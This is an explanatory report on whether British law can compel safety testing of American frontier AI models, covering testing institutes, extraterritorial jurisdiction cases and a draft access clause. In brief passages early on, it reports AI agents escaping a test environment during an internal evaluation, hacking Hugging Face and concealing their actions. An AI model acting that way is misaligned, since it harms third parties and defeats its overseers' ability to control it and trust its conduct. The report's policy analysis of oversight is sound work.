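# Can Britain require safety tests of American AI models, and do US tests make this unnecessary?

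## Who tests frontier AI models in Britain and the United States, and with what authority?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and newer models quickly replace them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) argued that governments should treat these models separately from other AI, partly because they develop new capabilities unpredictably and are hard to make reliably safe. American companies build and host most of the frontier models that people in Britain use.

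A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its public release. Testers may measure how far the model can get in breaking into a computer network without human help, and how much effort a user needs to get past the refusals its developer trained into it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this work in Britain, and CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, does it in the United States. Both depend on developers agreeing to the tests. Britain might replace that agreement with a legal obligation. Whether it can, and whether American testing would make the obligation unnecessary, depends in part on what the two bodies are already allowed to do.

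Such tests produce fairly concrete findings. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) cited AISI results from May on the longest cyber tasks that frontier models can be relied on to finish. Since late 2024 the length of these tasks had doubled every five months, and most of the latest models were well above that trend. The statement also covered a series of incidents over the summer, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) went beyond what their operators intended. Rough (2026) summarised the best-known case in *AI safety*, written for the House of Commons Library. Agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. Because such accidents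 can happen during internal evaluations, a government test timed to a model's public launch may come too late to prevent them.

### Four things a testing duty could mean

People who call for "mandatory testing" may have any of four obligations in mind, and the differences are large.

A duty to notify requires a developer to tell the state that it has trained a model above some threshold, or that it is about to release one. The state learns that the model exists and perhaps when it will launch. A company can comply cheaply by e-mail from anywhere in the world.

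A duty to give access requires the developer to let the state's own testers use the model for a period, on agreed technical terms. This is far more demanding for both sides, because the company has to expose an unreleased product and the state has to employ people who know how to test it.

If developers must run prescribed tests and hand over the results, they do the work themselves or pay a contractor to do it. The state then needs fewer testers of its own, but it has to trust the results or find a way to check them.

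A duty to wait for clearance forbids release until an authority agrees, as with medicines. Of the four obligations, only this one takes the release decision away from the company. If a law required only that testers get access for 30 days before launch, they could find a serious fault on day 29 and the company could still lawfully launch on day 30.

A statute can combine these duties or apply them in sequence as a model passes higher thresholds. No British statute currently imposes any of them on frontier developers.

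### AISI: expertise without compulsion

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month of its international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Rough describes it as the world's first state-sponsored organisation to focus on advanced AI safety in the public interest. Its main job is to test new types of model before and after release.

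By most accounts, AISI does that job well. It has over a hundred technical experts, according to a speech by Narayan (2026), the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say its pre-deployment evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities. They add that several other national institutes, and independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere, use Inspect, the software framework AISI wrote for running tests. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

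Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation. The institute relies on goodwill, which looked less secure after September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI and access stopped for 17 days.

AISI's lack of legal power matters most before a model is released, when it depends on the developer for access. Once the model is on sale, AISI can at least use it as a customer, though with less access than the developer could arrange. AISI's findings also have no legal effect. Even if every developer cooperated fully with testing, a developer that disagreed with AISI's judgment that a model was dangerous would still decide what to do.

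AISI's place in government has also changed. It developed inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government abolished in 2026. Kanishka Narayan is now the minister responsible for AI. He attends Cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister at the end of November, and the AISI web page that carries their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still places the institute within DSIT. AISI's status matters because a body that administered a legal duty would need a settled legal position, and a research unit inside a ministry lacks the independence that Parliament usually gives a regulator.

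### CAISI and the American framework

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute planned to run safety tests on leading models before and after deployment, according to NTIA, another Commerce agency. NTIA also recommended that the federal government encourage audits of the most capable closed models and require them "where authority exists". That qualification was needed because the institute had no statute behind it and worked through agreements. NIST announced the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after public release.

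The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On 30 September 2026, Morales (2026) reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By 12 October, both AISI and Reuters were calling the American body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

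The US testing centre, Britain's technical partner in Washington, may now work under the president's own staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the same report, the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. The account relies on unnamed officials, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had commented when Reuters published it.

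Two instruments set the terms on which the US government gets access to new models, and both are voluntary on paper. The earlier is an executive order of June 2026. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), the order calls for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. In terms of the four obligations, the order provides for access but doesn't compel it or require clearance. The article's full title calls the result a "De Facto" licensing system, which reflects a suspicion that the government has other means of getting what it wants.

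The later instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These are promises about how a company governs itself. An outside auditor may well find things that government testers would miss, but it works for the company that hired it, and the deadlines don't determine what a foreign government may see.

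The US government has earlier and perhaps more reliable access to the models than Britain, but neither instrument creates an American testing duty that Britain could simply copy or rely on.

### The British proposals since 2024

Britain has been promising its own AI law for more than two years. Labour's 2024 manifesto offered "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's legislative programme, contained a similar commitment. Ministers under Keir Starmer planned a short bill, which the Guardian reported in June 2025 would have required companies to hand over large models to AISI for testing. Ministers delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and partly because they worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They then spoke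 of a broader bill, but Starmer left office without passing either.

Rough confirms that no bill on the subject had appeared by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, but that power is aimed mainly at harms from illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used it.

The summer's incidents renewed pressure for legislation. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face hack or whether he was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, Woollacott reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new body with real powers to oversee the whole AI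 supply chain.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which shadows Narayan's department, made the most detailed case. It took evidence on 13 October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and senior officials. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, published on 18 November, found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps and made recommendations for each.

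The second gap on the list is "Lack of statutory powers for model access". The committee pointed out that AISI "is not a regulator". While cooperation is voluntary, a developer may keep a new model from AISI until launch, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing when officials and the company disagree about a model's safety. Other gaps correspond to other kinds of testing duty. The absence of safety evidence before release points towards a duty to run prescribed tests and hand over the results. The lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment comes closer to clearance, meaning a rule that nothing may launch without permission. A power to stop a release is milder than clearance because the state must act to prevent a launch, whereas under clearance a model cannot launch until the state approves it.

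Part of the committee's argument is constitutional, namely that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. That is a good reason for a British law even if every developer behaved perfectly. It also bears on American testing, since CAISI answers to a different electorate. It is a weaker reason for any particular duty, because a minister who receives a full notification and test results is already better placed to decide than one who hears of a model on launch day.

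The government has not gone that far. On 12 October, five weeks before the committee's report, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

On the same day as the speech, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the practices it wants developers to adopt. AISI wrote that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and hopes instead to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

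AISI and the committee do not directly contradict each other. AISI is a research body that depends on developers' goodwill, so it has good reason to reassure them, and ministers decide whether to legislate. But ministers have so far taken the same position as AISI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, asked AI companies on 30 November to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He wants Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to produce an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". One of its four proposed guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The nearest thing to domestic legislation is a set of possible changes to a cyber security bill for essential services.

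### Where the developers are, and what British law can do about it

The committee also observed that firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", which seems to undercut its own proposals. It is right about where the firms are based. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Meta and Google have theirs elsewhere in California. The large exception is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet. A British statute would have to settle whether a duty on "the developer" of Google's models fell on the London laboratory, a company in California, or both.

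The legal half of the remark is too broad, because "jurisdiction" covers two powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make rules for particular persons or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel compliance with those rules, and it normally ends at the state's borders.

Suppose Parliament required every company that offers a frontier model to British users to give AISI access 30 days before release, and a San Francisco company with no office, staff or money in Britain ignored the law. Britain's legal ground for the rule would be the supply of the model to British users, and a British regulator could find the company in breach and fine it. But British officials would need the consent of the American authorities to enter the company's data centre in Virginia and run the tests, or to take the fine from its American bank account. If the same company had a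 London office and a British bank account, the regulator could act against those.

Taken literally, the committee's phrase would mean that statutory access powers could bind almost none of the companies the committee wants them to cover. The phrase makes more sense as a warning that these powers would be harder to enforce against developers with less to lose in Britain.

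## Can Parliament impose testing duties on companies that are abroad?

Parliament has the power to make law for a company in California, so it can impose testing duties on one if it writes them clearly. It is less certain that a British court would read a particular Act as reaching that far, or that international law would allow Britain to claim the authority. An Act can bind a foreign company in a British court and still breach Britain's obligations to that company's home state.

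### Parliament's power and the courts' presumption

Under the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and Parliament can make laws about conduct anywhere in the world. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings gave the usual example in the 1930s: if Parliament makes it an offence to smoke in the streets of Paris, then it is an offence. English judges would have to convict a smoker who later came to London, though the French police would not enforce the law. International law doesn't change this inside Britain, because courts must apply clear statutory words even where they conflict with a treaty.

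Most Acts include nothing about conduct abroad, however, and judges then presume that Parliament meant to legislate only for the United Kingdom. In *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024), the Court of Appeal quoted Lord Rodger's explanation from an earlier case that asserting authority over another sovereign's subjects outside Britain would usually be "objectionable in terms of international comity and futile in practice". Comity is the courtesy that states show each other's laws and institutions, and it is not a binding rule.

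Parliament can displace the presumption by stating expressly that an Act applies abroad. The British offence of torture covers acts in the United Kingdom "or elsewhere", and the Bribery Act 2010 covers acts abroad by people with a defined close connection to Britain. Without such words, a court may still infer that Parliament meant an Act to apply abroad, but the threshold is fairly high. Judges consider the Act's purpose, whether that purpose would fail if the Act did not apply abroad, how practical enforcement would be, whether other legal means could achieve the same end, and whether the penalty is criminal or civil. The presumption is weak, and may not apply at all, where the person abroad is a British national.

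### Three attempts to get information from abroad

Requiring a company to give testers access to a model it keeps abroad is similar to demanding documents it keeps abroad. Three appeals since 2019 have dealt with demands by British authorities for overseas documents, and the authority lost one of them.

The defeat came in the UK Supreme Court's *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021). The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering group. Section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987 lets the SFO require people to produce documents, and refusal is a crime. The subsidiary handed over some documents in 2017 but said that any others were with its parent in the United States. When an executive vice president of the parent came to London for a meeting that July, the SFO gave the executive a notice demanding them. The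 parent had never carried on business in Britain.

A lower court upheld the notice because it saw a "sufficient connection" between the parent and the UK. All five Supreme Court justices disagreed. Section 2(3) did not expressly mention foreign companies. Since 1987 Parliament had also built a system of mutual legal assistance, in which Britain asks another state to obtain evidence and accepts safeguards on its use. The justices thought it unlikely that Parliament had meant the SFO to bypass that system with unilateral demands backed by criminal penalties. They also refused to read a "sufficient connection" test into the section, because that would have meant rewriting it.

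Many American technology companies are structured like KBR, with an American parent and a British subsidiary. If an Act required "developers" to give AISI access and made refusal a crime, but did not mention companies abroad, it would be open to the same challenge.

The tax authority, HMRC, had done better two years earlier against Tony Jimenez, a British national living in Dubai. HMRC doubted that he had given up his UK residence. According to *Jimenez* (2019), by the law firm RPC, HMRC sent a notice to his Dubai address in May 2016 asking for bank details and a record of his visits to Britain between 2004 and 2013. The notice was issued under Schedule 36 to the Finance Act 2008, which allows HMRC to demand from a "taxpayer" whatever it reasonably requires to check that person's tax position. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that failing to comply leads to a fine, while destroying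 or tampering with the documents is a crime.

Jimenez won at first instance, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. The appeal judges had to consider the principle, which Tattersall calls "trite" in *Extraterritoriality*, that governments do not seek to give their officials powers to enforce the law against people or property in another state. Lord Justice Leggatt thought that posting a letter to Dubai did not breach this principle, because HMRC performed no official act on foreign soil. Sending an officer to inspect premises there would have been different. *HMRC information notice held to have extraterritorial effect* (2019), on the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, described the ruling as part of a trend towards upholding such demands. In KBR, the Supreme Court interrupted that trend but did not overrule Jimenez. It distinguished the tax power because that power applied only to people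 who were or might be liable to UK tax, and because ignoring the notice was not a crime.

The third dispute is the closest to a testing duty, because it concerned large foreign companies selling into the British market. In March 2022 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, opened an investigation into a suspected cartel over the recycling of old vehicles. It believed that carmakers had agreed important parts of the arrangement abroad and put them into effect in Britain. Section 26 of the Competition Act 1998 allows the CMA to "require any person to produce to it a specified document". Using this power, the CMA sent notices covering the British subsidiaries of BMW and Volkswagen and their German parent companies, which had no British branch or office.

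BMW's parent declined to respond further, telling the CMA that the power did not extend to it and that volunteering the material might breach German and EU data protection law. The CMA fined it £30,000, plus £15,000 for each day it continued to refuse. In February 2023 the High Court and the Competition Appeal Tribunal, sitting together, quashed the penalty and called the CMA's reading of its power "aggressively extraterritorial".

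The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that ruling in January 2024. Section 2 of the Act bans cartels that are "implemented in the United Kingdom", or intended to be, even if every member is in America, Canada or Japan. Both sides accepted that the ban and the CMA's power to open an investigation reached abroad. The judges concluded that its power to demand documents for such an investigation must reach equally far unless Parliament had signalled otherwise, which it had not. They reasoned that a narrower power would leave a "gaping lacuna" and encourage conspirators to move offshore. There was also no equivalent of the mutual legal assistance statutes that had counted against the SFO, and the penalty was civil.

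The judges also agreed with the CMA about the power's limits. The CMA's barrister conceded that a dawn raid on premises abroad was "out of the question" and that collecting a penalty from a foreign company might be difficult. The court treated these as practical difficulties for a regulator that had no bearing on what Parliament had intended. It drew on the practice of the European Commission, which told the OECD in 2018 that it had so far refrained from enforcing procedural fines on companies outside the European Economic Area. The Commission often sent its demand to a subsidiary inside the area instead.

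The Competition and Markets Authority could also use this route. Competition law applies to an "undertaking", an economic unit that may contain many companies. The Court of Appeal held that a British subsidiary could be required to produce documents held by its foreign parent, even if it had no legal right to obtain them, because the group was responsible as a single undertaking. Ordinary company law treats each company as a separate legal person, so an AI statute would have to create this group responsibility expressly.

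BMW and Volkswagen both appealed again. Volkswagen's appeal, the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft) v Competition and Markets Authority*, began in February 2024 and ended without a judgment. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) records that both companies withdrew their appeals in June 2025, and that the CMA cut BMW's penalty to zero as part of the settlement. By then the cartel case had ended in fines of over £77 million. The companies to which the CMA addressed that decision included two American parent companies, Ford and General Motors.

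The Court of Appeal's ruling stands, though the Supreme Court has not tested it. The ruling makes it arguable that a power over foreign AI developers can be implied, especially if the underlying duty plainly covers them and the penalties are civil. But an arguable power is a poor basis for a testing duty, because a well-funded company has every reason to contest it and the 30-day testing window would close long before the litigation ended. The CMA waited nearly two years from its first notices for a ruling in its favour.

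### What Parliament must write to avoid doubt

Parliament has already drafted most of the necessary language. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 added section 44B to the Competition Act, which allows the CMA to give a notice "to a person who is outside the United Kingdom" and to demand documents held outside it. The recipient must either be someone whose activities the CMA is investigating or have a "UK connection". Those with a connection include British nationals, people habitually resident in the UK, companies incorporated there and anyone who "carries on business in the United Kingdom". These rules took effect on 1 January 2025, according to SCL's *Digital markets and competition law sections of DMCC Act in force*.

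The 2024 Act gives the CMA the same reach abroad for market studies and market investigations, which examine how a market works and don't require the CMA to suspect any company of breaking the law. This matters because a testing duty would also apply to companies suspected of nothing, whereas a cartel investigation requires reasonable suspicion. In market studies and market investigations, every recipient abroad must fall within one of the listed categories, such as carrying on business in Britain. Parliament has thus accepted that a foreign company's British business can by itself justify a compulsory demand.

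The consumer protection rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 go further and cover anyone who, in the course of business, "by any means directs activities" to consumers in the United Kingdom. That wording suits online services better, since a developer can have millions of British users without an office or employee in the country. The Online Safety Act's test of "links with the United Kingdom" and the EU AI Act's coverage of providers established outside the EU serve a similar purpose.

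A company can also contest a notice that was not properly served. The CMA may now send a notice to an email address that the recipient publishes, or to another address where it reasonably believes the notice will come to the recipient's attention. Criminal penalties need more care than civil ones. The digital markets rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 have a separate section limiting how far offences apply abroad, and after KBR a drafter would be sensible to rely on civil penalties for overseas companies.

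None of these provisions would be enough for AI testing if Parliament copied them, because they concern documents and information that already exist. A testing duty may require a company to set up secure access, switch off safeguards for the testers or run new experiments, and somebody in California would have to do that work. A court could easily read a power to "require information" as not covering it. The Act would have to specify the actions it requires and state that they may take place outside the United Kingdom.

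### The grounds that international law recognises

International lawyers usually ask whether a state has a recognised connection to the person or conduct it wants to regulate. Territory is the most secure connection. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, including conduct that begins abroad but is completed at home. The effects principle extends this to conduct that takes place wholly abroad but has substantial consequences at home. Nationality allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The protective principle allows a state to act against foreign conduct that threatens its essential interests. The standard examples are counterfeiting its currency and spying on it.

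The classic statement of how far states may apply their laws abroad is the Lotus case of 1927. The French steamer Lotus had struck a Turkish vessel on the high seas in 1926, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch when the Lotus reached Constantinople. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule permitting the prosecution. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, decided the case on its president's casting vote. It held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to people and acts outside their territory unless a rule forbids it. It also held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission.

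Later treaties reversed the Lotus result for collisions at sea. Many lawyers now also reject the broad freedom Lotus gave states, and would require a genuine link between a state and what it regulates. The ban on exercising power in foreign territory is more widely accepted today. A British testing duty doesn't depend on the broad reading of Lotus if Parliament ties the duty to something that happens in Britain.

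European competition law gives an example of such a tie. In 1988 the European Court of Justice ruled on a price-fixing agreement among wood pulp producers, most of them based outside the European Community, in countries including Canada and the United States. The producers argued that the Community was regulating conduct beyond its territory. The court held that jurisdiction depended on where they carried out the agreement rather than where they made it. They had carried it out inside the Community by selling pulp there at the agreed prices, so the case fell under ordinary territorial jurisdiction, whether or not they had used local subsidiaries or agents.

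British law has since moved closer to a pure effects test. According to the law firm Bristows' *DMCC Act*, the CMA can now investigate agreements that companies carry out entirely abroad, provided that the probable effect on British trade is "immediate, substantial and foreseeable". American courts adopted such a test much earlier, under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Britain objected, and in 1980 it passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act, which allows ministers to forbid British businesses to comply with certain foreign orders. This history makes it awkward for Washington to call the principle illegitimate. It also shows that a state can legislate against a foreign rule it considers excessive, whether or not lawyers think the other state has jurisdiction.

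### Does a duty to test before release regulate conduct in America?

American engineers will have trained the model on American chips before a pre-deployment evaluation starts, and the model would stay on an American server for the 30 days of testing. A developer could fairly object that Britain was regulating its conduct in the United States before anything had happened in Britain. In the wood pulp case, by contrast, buyers inside the Community had already paid the fixed prices.

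The reply is that Britain would be regulating the supply of the model to British users and requiring the developer to test it first. A company that never offers its model in Britain would have no duty to test it. The cartel ban in section 2 supports this reading. It covers agreements that are merely "intended to be" implemented in the United Kingdom, so British law already places duties on foreign companies before the British part of their plan has begun.

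This answer works well for a duty to give AISI access 30 days before British launch, or to wait for clearance before supplying British users. It would not work well for a rule that forbade release anywhere in the world until AISI approved, because Britain would then be using British sales as an excuse to control American ones.

The line is harder to draw in practice because developers like to launch everywhere on the same day. A British waiting period would either delay the American launch or give British users the model later. The company would choose between the two, so the rule would probably still be lawful. The burden still matters for comity, and it would grow quickly if twenty other countries each imposed their own 30-day wait.

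### An illustrative clause

A duty to give access, drafted with these cases in mind, might read as follows. "The Institute" means AISI, and regulations would define "frontier model".

> (1) A developer must give the Institute access to a frontier model for testing at least 30 days before first supplying the model in the United Kingdom.
>
> (2) A developer supplies a model in the United Kingdom if, directly or through others, it (a) provides the model, or a service that runs on it, to users in the United Kingdom, or (b) publishes the model for download and by any means directs it to people in the United Kingdom.
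>
> (3) A developer that develops a frontier model in the United Kingdom must give the same access at least 30 days before supplying the model anywhere.
>
> (4) This section applies to developers, models, information and acts of compliance outside the United Kingdom.
>
> (5) The Institute may serve a notice on a developer by email, or on any company in the developer's group that carries on business in the United Kingdom. A group company served with a notice is answerable for the developer's compliance.
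>
> (6) A breach of this section carries a civil penalty and is not an offence.

If a San Francisco company runs its model in Virginia and sells subscriptions to people in Leeds, subsection (2)(a) covers it, and subsection (4) removes the argument that defeated the SFO. The words "through others" cover a company that sells access to its model wholesale to another firm, which builds the product that British customers see. Such a company may not know where its customers' customers live, so a fair regulator would excuse it if it had taken reasonable steps to find out. A company that launched in America first would have no duties until 30 days before it opened the service to Britain.

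The clause doesn't cover a model that an American company uses only internally, which is a serious gap because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an internal evaluation. Parliament could try to close it by borrowing the effects test from competition law and covering internal models likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect in Britain. But the test is supposed to find out whether a model can do such damage, so the developer and AISI would be arguing about that before anyone had tested the model. The protective principle is no safer a legal basis, because states have mostly invoked it against conduct aimed at them, and a laboratory accident isn't aimed at any state.

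Parliament would do better to base a duty on the company's other business in Britain. A developer that already sells one model in Britain carries on business there, and in the market-study powers Parliament treated that as enough to compel a company to provide information. Parliament could therefore require such a developer to notify AISI of its most capable internal models and any serious incidents involving them. Requiring hands-on access to a model that nobody in Britain will use would go much further, and the precedents don't clearly support it.

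Open weights are a harder case still. A developer releases open weights when it publishes a trained model's numerical parameters, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Often there is no sale or customer account, and the file may be on a server that neither the developer nor Britain controls. Under subsection (2)(b), a developer that promotes the model to British businesses, or offers them support, has directed it to people in the United Kingdom. A developer that only uploads the file probably hasn't, even if thousands of people in Britain download it.

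Parliament could drop the requirement that a developer direct its model at Britain, and count making a model available online as supplying it. Britain would then be claiming authority over nearly everything on the open internet, and could hardly object when other countries claimed the same over British publishers. Yet the case for testing before release is unusually strong here, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The drafter has to accept either a weak claim to jurisdiction or a large exception to the testing duty. As a compromise, Parliament could count availability as supply only for models above a very high capability threshold, and exempt developers that take reasonable steps to block British downloads, although some copies would still reach Britain.

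Google DeepMind's laboratory, by contrast, is in London, so Britain has territorial jurisdiction, and jurisdiction based on nationality too if the company doing the work is incorporated in Britain. The presumption against applying statutes abroad therefore has almost no role. Even in KBR, the UK Supreme Court accepted that the SFO could make a British company produce documents it held overseas. American ownership doesn't change this, and subsection (5) would let AISI serve the London company and hold it answerable for a parent that controlled the release.

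The word "develops" is hard to define, because researchers in London may design a model that colleagues in California help to train on chips in a third place. A workable definition would probably depend on where the people directing the training are, since computing work is easy to move between data centres. Subsection (3) is the only part of the clause that could delay a launch in America, and it has the strongest legal basis, so the developers most exposed to British law would be those that had chosen to do their research in Britain. Parliament could avoid penalising them by deleting the subsection and treating London-built models like any others, but it would then have no say over a model that a London team built and released only abroad.

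## What happened when British rules were applied to US technology companies?

British authorities have taken action against the message board 4chan, the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and Apple under three laws that apply to companies abroad. Britain has not fully got what it wanted from any of the three, although other American companies have complied with some of the same laws.

### 4chan and the Online Safety Act

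The Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on search engines and on services where users can see each other's posts. It covers any such service that has "links with the United Kingdom", wherever the operator is. A service has these links if it has a significant number of British users or if Britain is one of its target markets. The Act also applies if people in Britain can use the service and there are reasonable grounds to think its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. The Act has no "country of origin" rule, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) pointed out, so an American company cannot satisfy it by obeying American law.

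In the spring of 2025, Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, began asking 4chan for its assessment of the risk from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. 4chan provided neither. In August, according to a timeline by the law firm Katten, Ofcom threatened a fine of £20,000 plus £100 a day, and it imposed penalties on 13 October. The daily penalties eventually totalled £6,000. In March 2026, Ofcom added £450,000 for the lack of age checks on pornography, £50,000 over the risk assessment and £20,000 over the site's terms of service, according to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026). The total of £546,000 is small compared with the legal maximum, which is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

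4chan says it has no presence or infrastructure outside the United States and has refused to pay Ofcom's fines. When Ofcom sent payment details for the £520,000 it imposed in March, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated image of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

4chan also sued Ofcom. It filed the case in the federal court in Washington on 27 August 2025, together with Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment campaigns. The two sites claimed that Ofcom had violated their constitutional rights to free speech, to protection from unreasonable searches and to remain silent, and that it should have served some of its documents through the US-UK treaty on mutual legal assistance. The existence of this kind of channel had counted against the Serious Fraud Office in the KBR case.

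The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, cautioned companies against complying with foreign censorship requirements and named the Online Safety Act as a threat to constitutional principles, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But on 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan's suit without deciding whether Ofcom's demands were constitutional.

### What American courts will do for a British regulator

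Ofcom won because of the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which protects foreign governments and their agencies from most civil suits in the United States. The forums relied on the Act's exception for commercial activity. Contreras rejected that argument because Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses don't ordinarily do. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

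The ruling would help a British body that enforced a testing duty, because a US developer could not easily persuade a federal judge to order that body to stop, even if the developer's objections had merit. AISI's immunity might be less secure under today's voluntary arrangements. If AISI signed an access contract with a developer and then leaked the model's details, the developer could argue that AISI had acted like any private customer and that the commercial exception applied.

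Immunity from being sued doesn't help a regulator collect money, however. If a company has no assets in Britain, Ofcom would have to obtain a British court order for the debt and then ask an American court to enforce it. American courts regularly enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, such as damages for a broken contract, but they generally refuse to enforce fines. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In 1892 the US Supreme Court explained that the test is whether a judgment's purpose is to punish an offence against the public or to compensate a private person, whatever the judgment is called.

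Many American states, including California, also have a statute on foreign money judgments that expressly excludes fines and penalties. English courts apply much the same rule to foreign governments, so Britain has little reason to call it hostile. Calling a penalty "civil" helps to persuade a British court that a power applies abroad, but it probably would not persuade an American court to collect the penalty.

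4chan has a second defence, because American courts also refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quoted the part of Contreras's opinion that mentions a 1995 decision in which an American court refused to enforce a British libel judgment. Contreras didn't need these remarks to decide the case, so they don't bind later judges, and Byrne has an obvious interest in emphasising them. A frontier developer would find this defence harder to use, because an order to let testers use a model is further from censorship than an order about what users may post. The developer might still call the order an unreasonable search, but it would hardly need a constitutional argument, since the rule against enforcing fines would apply anyway.

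Going to an American court would also be risky for Ofcom, because under the immunity statute a foreign state that sues in the United States loses its protection against counterclaims arising from the same dispute. Byrne wrote that Ofcom turning up would be "a gift" to 4chan.

Congress could remove the immunity. Two bills before it in October 2026, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign agencies over what supporters call censorship orders, according to Byrne, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). A testing order might not be covered, depending on how Congress defined censorship.

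### Cutting off a service inside Britain

Ofcom also has an option under the Online Safety Act that doesn't depend on American courts. It can ask the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, for two kinds of order against other businesses. A service restriction order requires companies that support the offending service, such as payment firms and advertising networks, to stop working with it. If that would not be enough, an access restriction order can require internet providers or app stores to block British users' access to the service. Judges can make interim versions of both orders in urgent cases. These businesses usually have British operations to protect, so they are likely to obey.

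In October 2026 Byrne still described a block on 4chan as something Ofcom might seek, and said his client had "already priced that in". 4chan would lose some visitors if it were blocked, but many of them could get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told a Commons committee on 20 October 2026 that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom had issued under the Act since March 2025. Tsai's post cites the political blog Guido Fawkes for this. The blog also reported that four of the fined sites had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged. Dawes accepted that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when "we won't be able to recover that money".

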